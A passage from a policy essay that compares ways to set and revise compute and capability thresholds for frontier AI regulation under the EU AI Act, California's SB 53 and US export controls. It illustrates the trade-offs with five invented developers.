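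Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP and released it before the duties began to apply in August 2025. Providers of models released before then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. If this transition period also covers notification, Meta may be able to wait until 2027 to notify the Commission and then argue that the model, by then about three years old, is no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission accepts that argument, the model would leave the class before Meta had to comply with any of the duties, even though its weights are permanently available.

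### Fixed hazard levels in the Code of Practice

The rules consider fixed levels of danger only after a model is classified as having systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, signatories agree to consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

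For each risk, a provider sets risk tiers, measurable levels defined mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has yet reached. The provider uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and plans safeguards for the higher ones. A biological tier might begin where a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. That level stays the same when somebody releases a better model. The tiers are framework thresholds, so they don't determine who is covered.

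As under SB 53, providers may set different levels for the same hazard and revise them later. The Code also cannot keep the tier requirement in force for a provider that the frontier-relative definition no longer covers. If D left the class because its model was behind the leaders, it would no longer need to set a biological tier, even if its model had just reached the level at which A's tier begins.

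One part of the Code deals directly with the spread of a capability by exempting providers from the chapter's security commitment for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that guarding weights achieves little once the public has something better. But "capabilities" is general, and a model could be weaker overall than an open-weight model while being more useful for hacking, so a separate test for each hazard would be safer.

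Many leading providers have accepted these commitments by signing the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta did not sign it. A provider that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission expects it to explain how, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The Act does not require that provider to use tiers, but they may be the easiest way for it to show that it has assessed its risks.

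### The proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶

Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to limit coverage to the most advanced models. They proposed that the regulator review it twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly training has become more efficient. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold, in their case to reduce the burden on local firms. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have removed the presumption from every model by the French company Mistral on Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states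 on the issue that September.

The Commission has moved slowly since. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months.

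The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP. The page links to the guidelines but not to any delegated act. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 52* page doesn't link to a list or to any designation decision. The Commission may know from notifications which models are in the class, but outsiders have no official list to check the threshold against.

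The order of these priorities is a problem for the 2025 proposal. A higher threshold would leave more followers below it, which would make designation more important. If the Commission raised the threshold first and clarified the designation criteria later, it would stop covering those followers automatically before it had settled how to designate the hazardous ones.

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack in July 2026, may be a case of this kind. If Epoch AI's estimate for its predecessor is right, K3 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP with about 1.7 times its predecessor's training compute, but would need about 17 times as much to reach 10²⁶. A 1.7-fold increase between two generations is quite plausible. If the threshold had been 10²⁶, the Commission would probably have had to designate K3 to bring it into the class.

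### The five developers at each threshold

The table assumes that all five invented developers offer their models in the EU and that the duties already apply to them.

| Developer | Group it belongs to | Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | frontier and hazard | covered | covered |
| B, a new laboratory at the frontier | frontier and hazard | covered | covered |
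| C, a rich follower | neither | covered unless it shows that its model is weak | covered unless it shows that its model is weak |
| D, an efficient open-weight developer | hazard only | covered unless it shows that its model is behind the frontier | only by designation |
| E, a small firm that distils | hazard only | only by designation | only by designation |

B has the same duties as A at either threshold, whereas SB 53 imposes only basic duties on B because its revenue is low. C can leave the class if the Commission accepts that its model is weak, but the Commission could then designate the model if many people used it.

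Only D's position changes when the threshold rises. With the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, D has to notify the Commission, which gives the Commission a reason to look at the model before release. With the threshold at 10²⁶, D doesn't have to notify. If D also publishes its model under a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions, it no longer has to give regulators technical documentation, including test results. The Commission would then have to rely on designation to cover D, without the information from D that would help it decide.

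The Commission would have a better chance of finding out about E. A closed model above 10²³ FLOP still needs technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that may deserve designation. In Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the panel has 60 experts. But documentation with only general benchmark results would not show that E's model had reached H, so somebody would have to test the model for the hazard.

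Even if D is in the class, the people who modify its model may not be. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For D's model, that is 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and removing its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule is meant to capture changes that significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could treat the removal of safeguards as significant despite the low compute, but it would still have to find the person responsible. D could also try to avoid the rules by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. A company that built D's model into a product for the EU market would then take on the provider's duties, but nobody would have them for copies that people download and run themselves.

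### Purpose, wording and effect

The Act's purpose is mostly frontier-relative. The Commission describes the compute threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, but it also refers to society's adaptation, which shows some concern for how dangerous a given capability remains.

The wording combines several targets:

| Part of the rules | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities, Article 3(64) | The frontier, with no stated margin |
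| Presumption, Article 51(2) | Neither target, because the number is fixed |
| Duty to update, Article 51(3) | The frontier |
| Designation for capability | The frontier, unless the Commission reads "equivalent" broadly |
| Designation for impact | Possibly a fixed hazard, or wide use |
| Risk tiers in the Code | Fixed hazard levels, for models already in the class |

In practice, the unchanged 10²⁵ FLOP threshold determines most cases. It covers the leading models and a growing number behind them, including some that a frontier-relative law would miss. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 77 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 24 exceed 10²⁶, so even the higher threshold might cover more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

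The Commission may enforce the rules against fewer providers than they cover. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and Arab 48 reported in October that it was reviewing replies from more than 30 unnamed companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Its requests did not imply that any of them had broken the law. Soares reports that SaferAI, one of the groups that called for active enforcement, wants regulators to focus on the few providers of the most capable models. If the AI Office did so, D could be subject to every duty but rarely hear from the regulator.

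The present threshold also covers hazardous followers only temporarily. In the earlier example, more efficient training lowers the compute needed to reach H to less than 10²⁵ FLOP within 20 to 33 months. After that, a new follower can reach H without triggering the presumption, and the Commission has to find and designate its model under rules that still refer to the frontier.

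## Revising a threshold and combining the two targets

A compute threshold that nobody changes eventually fits neither target. Lawmakers can appoint someone to revise it, but that person has to know which target the law has, because the same development may be a reason to raise the threshold under one target and to lower it under the other. No revision lets one number serve both targets, so a law meant to cover both the leading developers and hazardous followers needs more than one test.

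### Three ways to revise the number

Erben and colleagues compare three ways of keeping a compute threshold current: an automatic link to the largest training run, scheduled reviews, and continuous assessment by an expert body.

An automatic link might set the threshold at one tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then change as soon as the frontier does, without a committee having to revise it. But a developer planning a run can't know which threshold will apply when the run ends two to six months later, since a rival's release may have raised it several-fold. A law could reduce this uncertainty by applying the threshold in force on the day training begins.

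The link also lets leading companies influence the threshold through what they disclose. A company could overstate the size of a run to raise the threshold and exempt its own smaller models, or hide a run to hold the threshold down and keep its rivals covered. Erben and colleagues suggest following the trend across frontier models instead of the single largest run, which makes any one disclosure matter less.

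Their most serious objection is that the link may miss gains in algorithmic efficiency. Under a frontier-relative target, this matters when a new leader needs far less compute than its rivals. The objection is decisive under a fixed-hazard target, because the link moves the threshold in the wrong direction.

Reviews scheduled once or twice a year give a regulator time to consult industry and outside experts. However, developers know the dates and may time their training runs or disclosures around them. The threshold can also become badly outdated between reviews. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run will equal only about 1/21 of the largest run after six months and 1/45 after a year. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that a six-monthly review assume training compute will double before the next one. They also propose publishing non-binding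 ranges for future thresholds so that developers can plan.

With continuous assessment, a permanent body can change the threshold whenever the evidence justifies it, and its staff build up expertise that a committee that meets only occasionally lacks. Such a body needs money, skilled people and rules that keep its decisions transparent. Developers may also face assessments they could not plan for. Strategic disclosure remains possible, since a company could try to influence the next change by reporting a capability it never intends to deploy.

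Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment in their detailed comparison, but their summary recommends reviews twice a year. These approaches are compatible, because permanent staff could monitor developments all year and normally change the threshold only on fixed dates, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. California's SB 53 provides for annual reviews on fixed dates, but the reviewers can only recommend changes.

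### The target decides the direction

| New evidence | Response under a frontier-relative target | Response under a fixed-hazard target |
|---|---|---|
| The largest runs have grown tenfold | Raise the threshold tenfold | Leave it |
| Training has become three times as efficient | Leave it, unless a leader now falls below it | Lower it to a third |
| Society has better defences against the hazard | Leave it | Raise H, and the threshold with it |
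| The regulator has too few staff | Raise it, which narrows the margin | Find cheaper tests, since raising it gives up hazardous models |

Suppose a regulator is setting a threshold that has to last six months. A, the invented leader, has the largest run at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and D has just reached H with 1.2×10²⁵. A regulator following the frontier expects the largest run to grow to about 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP and sets the threshold at a tenth of that, 1.1×10²⁶. A regulator following H has to allow for better methods, so it sets the threshold at the compute a developer like D would need to reach H six months later. That is 6.9×10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency triples each year and 4.9×10²⁴ if it improves sixfold each year. The two regulators' thresholds therefore differ by a factor of 15 to 22. E, which used 5×10²⁴ FLOP, is below the hazard threshold at the slower rate and barely above it at the faster one.

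The law therefore has to name the target, because if it only says to keep a threshold "up to date", each reviewer will choose their own. Lowering the threshold also brings in old, weaker models, so Erben and colleagues would do it only as a last resort, after trying other regulatory tools.

### A frontier test with power to designate others

One such tool is designation. A frontier test covers the routine cases, and the regulator designates other models one by one. The EU has this power, but its standard for designation refers to the most advanced models. If a law let the regulator designate any model that reaches H, D could not avoid designation by pointing out that better models exist.

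A frontier test based on capability covers A and B but not C. A test set at a tenth of the largest run's compute also covers C, for no good reason. D and E aren't covered until somebody tests their models, and by then D may have published its weights. Requiring a short notice period before anyone publishes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would give the regulator time to test D's model first. Developers of harmless open-weight models would also have to give notice, but this is a small burden.

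Designation is hard to predict, but a regulator can make it more predictable by publishing the hazard test and the pass mark, so that D can check its own model before release.

### A compute filter followed by a capability test

Regulators could instead require every developer above a modest compute threshold to test for the hazard, and impose the main duties only on those whose models reach H. With a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, A, B, C and D would have to test, but E would not. C would have no further duties after the test. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would bring in E, along with everyone else who spends more than about $700,000 on a training run, at the price used earlier.

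Vanschoren's other trigger for the expensive tests, an intended high-risk use, helps with developers like E. If E sold its model to companies that test network security, that intended use would trigger the tests regardless of compute. The trigger would not cover a model that E sells as a general assistant but that customers use for hacking.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan object to using danger as the trigger for a law. They argue that this would give developers a reason not to investigate or disclose what their models can do, while the public still depends on developers for most of what it knows about those models. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A compute filter addresses part of this objection by requiring developers to test whether or not they suspect danger, but it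 doesn't stop them from testing badly.

### Duties that grow with the developer

A law could assign duties based on hazard level and adjust how elaborate they are to the developer's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American financial institutions already face different requirements depending on characteristics such as size. In an AI law, every developer with a model above H might have to run a standard test, maintain safeguards and report incidents. Only large developers would also have to pay for outside audits or keep a team on call at all hours.

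The choice of size measure matters most for B. B would get the lightest version if size were measured by revenue, although it spent about $210 million on one training run. D has more revenue than B but spent much less on training. Spending is a better guide to what B can afford, while a revenue test may suit a company that makes money from a cheap model.

E's model is just as dangerous if E has little revenue, so a legislature should scale the paperwork to a developer's revenue but keep the safeguards the same. Some duties cannot be scaled down; for example, a developer either publishes its weights or keeps them private.

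In principle, this design covers all four developers above H. But E can only find out that it is above H by testing, so many small developers must test models that turn out to be harmless. A free automated test from the regulator would reduce the cost, but some developers would still need help to run it properly.

### Rules that attach to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay in SB 53's revenue test.

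They argue in part that training compute is becoming harder to define. They ask whether to count a failed run twice, and how to count a model that continues to learn after release. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. Regulators can answer such questions, but states may answer them differently, and companies can exploit the details.

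They also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer may fail to protect a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its systems. A capable model may lack knowledge of how to create biological threats, while a much weaker model at the same company has it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is very dangerous alone.

Once a company threshold covers a developer, it covers the developer's small models too. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A model threshold at that level would have missed it. A company threshold would also cover a cheap product that A distils from its largest model. The law could then require A to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, without having to define when an update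 becomes a new model.

Of the five developers, the $1 billion test certainly covers A. It covers B if B's $210 million run was less than about a fifth of its yearly spending on AI research and development. It covers C if C's run, which cost about $105 million, was less than about a tenth of that spending, which is plausible for a company with $20 billion in revenue. D and E are far below the threshold. The test is better than a revenue test because B's coverage depends on its budget rather than its sales, but C would still have duties for no good reason.

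Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid in which a company is covered once it has trained a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or with $100 million of compute. This clearly includes both B and C, and it brings back the problem of counting compute.

They expect a company threshold to need fewer updates, because the firms at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The benchmark lead has often passed between models from the same few firms, which supports this. But the dollar amount still has to change. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026. Some of that paid for serving customers, but $1 billion a year is probably already well below what the leaders spend on research and development.

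A company might divide its budget among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat connected companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. Because so few firms are at the frontier, such an attempt would be easy to notice.

They take more seriously the objection that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous. In that case, they think regulating the leading companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. A separate company-based law could work if only a manageable number of followers had the capability, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining developers. Their proposal is therefore a better way to pursue a frontier-relative target, and it leaves D and E to other measures.

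### A level that floats with open models

The US AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tied its export-control threshold to the models anyone could already download. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for allied countries. It excluded published weights, however powerful the model, and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one.

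Let O(t) be the capability of the best open-weight model at time t. A floating level covers a closed model only while

c(m) ≥ O(t).

If open-weight models trail the best models by a time L, then O(t) is roughly where the frontier was L ago, and the floating level works like a frontier-relative threshold with a margin of L. For hacking, AISI's estimate of the lag would give a margin of four to seven months. The margin would shrink if open-weight models began to catch up, and if one took the lead, the threshold would cover no closed model.

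Suppose D's model is the best open-weight model available. Whether C needs a licence then depends on whether "powerful" refers to compute or capability. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS treated compute as a reasonable proxy for performance. If compute is the measure, D's 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP is far below 10²⁶, so its release exempts no one, and C needs a licence to export a model weaker than one that is free to download. If capability is the measure, C's model is exempt. A and B need a licence on either reading, and D and E never do.

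The capability version suits controls on access to weights, where the EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption, but not duties to test models or report incidents.

The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls open-sourcing a possible escape hatch, since a developer could avoid needing a licence by publishing. It argues that this might push countries with limited access to American technology towards open models, including Chinese ones. The release of a single open model could also lift the control from every weaker closed model, even if the open model's developer was outside the regulating country's jurisdiction.

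The floating level has never been tested in practice. BIS later announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

A similar exemption has since appeared in a different kind of policy. On 3 June 2026, President Trump signed an order calling for a framework for testing models before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the resulting voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models and that the White House does not plan to publish it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) cites sources who said open models could be added later. For testing before release, the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because D cannot recall an open-weight model if somebody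 discovers the danger after release.

### Who is missed and who is burdened

In the table, a developer is missed if its model is in the frontier group or the hazard group but the main duties do not apply to the developer. C's model is in neither group, so any duty on C is an unjustified burden, except perhaps a test to establish that its model is below H.

| Design | Main duties fall on | Missed | Burdened without reason |
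|---|---|---|---|
| Capability margin d, with designation at H | A and B; D and E once designated | D and E until somebody tests them | nobody |
| Compute filter at 10²⁵ FLOP, then a test for H | A, B and D | E | C, for one test |
| Duties at H, scaled to size | A, B, D and E | E, if it never tests | C and small harmless developers, for one test |
| Company spending above $1 billion | A, probably C, perhaps B | D, E, perhaps B | probably C |
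| Company that has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP | A, B and C | D and E | C |
| Floating level, judged by capability | A and B | D and E | nobody |
| Floating level, judged by compute | A, B and C | D and E | C |

Only the designs that include a test for H can cover D without covering every developer that uses as much compute as D, and none of those designs reliably identifies E. A legislature that cares about known hazards therefore has to pay for testing developers that its main threshold doesn't cover, or accept that some hazardous developers will remain unknown.

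### When the capability is already widespread

Once many people can run a model above H, duties on the remaining developers do little to control access. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They find it much easier to justify a large investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

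One safeguard against biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A manufacturer can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This works the same way whether the customer got advice from A's model, D's model, or a textbook. A customer might split an order among several manufacturers or find one that doesn't screen, so screening is most useful when every manufacturer does it and they can share warnings about suspicious orders. Screening does not stop attacks that need no synthetic DNA.

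For hacking, the corresponding measure is to repair software faster. A patch protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published patch into a working attack. A hospital that installs patches after 20 days is safe from that attack. If a model cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 18 days unless it also speeds up. Software companies can help by installing patches automatically, but hospitals and power companies may first have to check that a patch won't interrupt their equipment.

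These measures place duties on DNA manufacturers, software companies and infrastructure operators, so none of the five AI developers has to comply as a developer. A and B can still contribute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most advanced models to be especially useful for defence, and A could let software companies search their code with a new model before the public gets it.

### Signs that a threshold has lost its target

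A regulator can judge any threshold by two proportions: the share of covered developers that belong to the target group, and the share of the target group that is covered. SB 53 requires A and C to write a safety framework. If the target is the frontier group, A and B, then half of the covered developers belong to it and half of the group is covered. If the target is the hazard group, A, B, D and E, half of the covered developers still belong to it, but only a quarter of the group is covered.

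A regulator can use the reports that covered developers file to count those the law was not meant to cover, but it needs information from sources the law does not cover to count the hazardous or leading developers that the threshold misses.

| Sign | What it suggests | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A growing share of covered models is far behind the best | The threshold is too wide for a frontier-relative target | Release dates and scores of covered models |
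| A leading model comes from an uncovered developer | The law is missing part of the frontier | Scores of leading models, compared with a list of covered developers |
| An uncovered model has a dangerous capability | The law is missing part of the hazard group | The same hazard tests on covered and uncovered models |
| Most hazardous models enter by designation | The automatic test no longer finds them | Numbers of designated and automatically covered models |
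| Many models fall just below the threshold | Developers may be avoiding it | Compute reports from some way below the threshold |
| Compute and capability rank models differently | The proxy is failing | Compute for each training phase, with test results |

A growing number of covered old models is a fault only under a frontier-relative target. A fixed-hazard law should keep covering those models if they are above H, and evaluations can help determine whether they are. Erben and colleagues take consistent findings of little risk in covered models as a sign that the threshold is too low. A regulator that uses evaluations mainly for early warning should be slower to draw that conclusion about the leading models, because it would expect harmless results before a danger appears.

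If many models fall just below the threshold, developers may be avoiding the law, or a popular chip cluster may happen to produce training runs of that size. Reports from developers at half the threshold or more would let a regulator see whether this pattern appeared after the law took effect and moved when the threshold changed.

The regulator should monitor the relationship between compute and capability even if the counts look normal. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training runs is ending, with serious consequences for rules that depend on that progress. If models with similar compute begin to score very differently on the same tests, the regulator needs a different measure, because changing the threshold would not restore the link between compute and capability.

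A regulator has to search deliberately to find dangerous models that the law doesn't cover. Suppose it tests 20 uncovered models chosen at random and finds none above H. At 95 percent confidence, the true share above H could be as high as 17 percent, even if the test never misses the capability. Among 200 uncovered models, that would be more than 30. The regulator will learn more by starting with the strongest open-weight models and those that perform unusually well for their compute, then adding a random sample to catch developers like E.

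The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has recommended that the federal government monitor open-weight models in a similar way. Officials would collect evidence about capabilities and risks, track the gap between open and proprietary models, and compare these indicators with thresholds set in advance. Doing so makes it harder to explain away a bad result. A fixed-hazard law could require a review as soon as testing shows that one open-weight model it doesn't cover is hazardous, without waiting for a trend, because anyone can already download that model.
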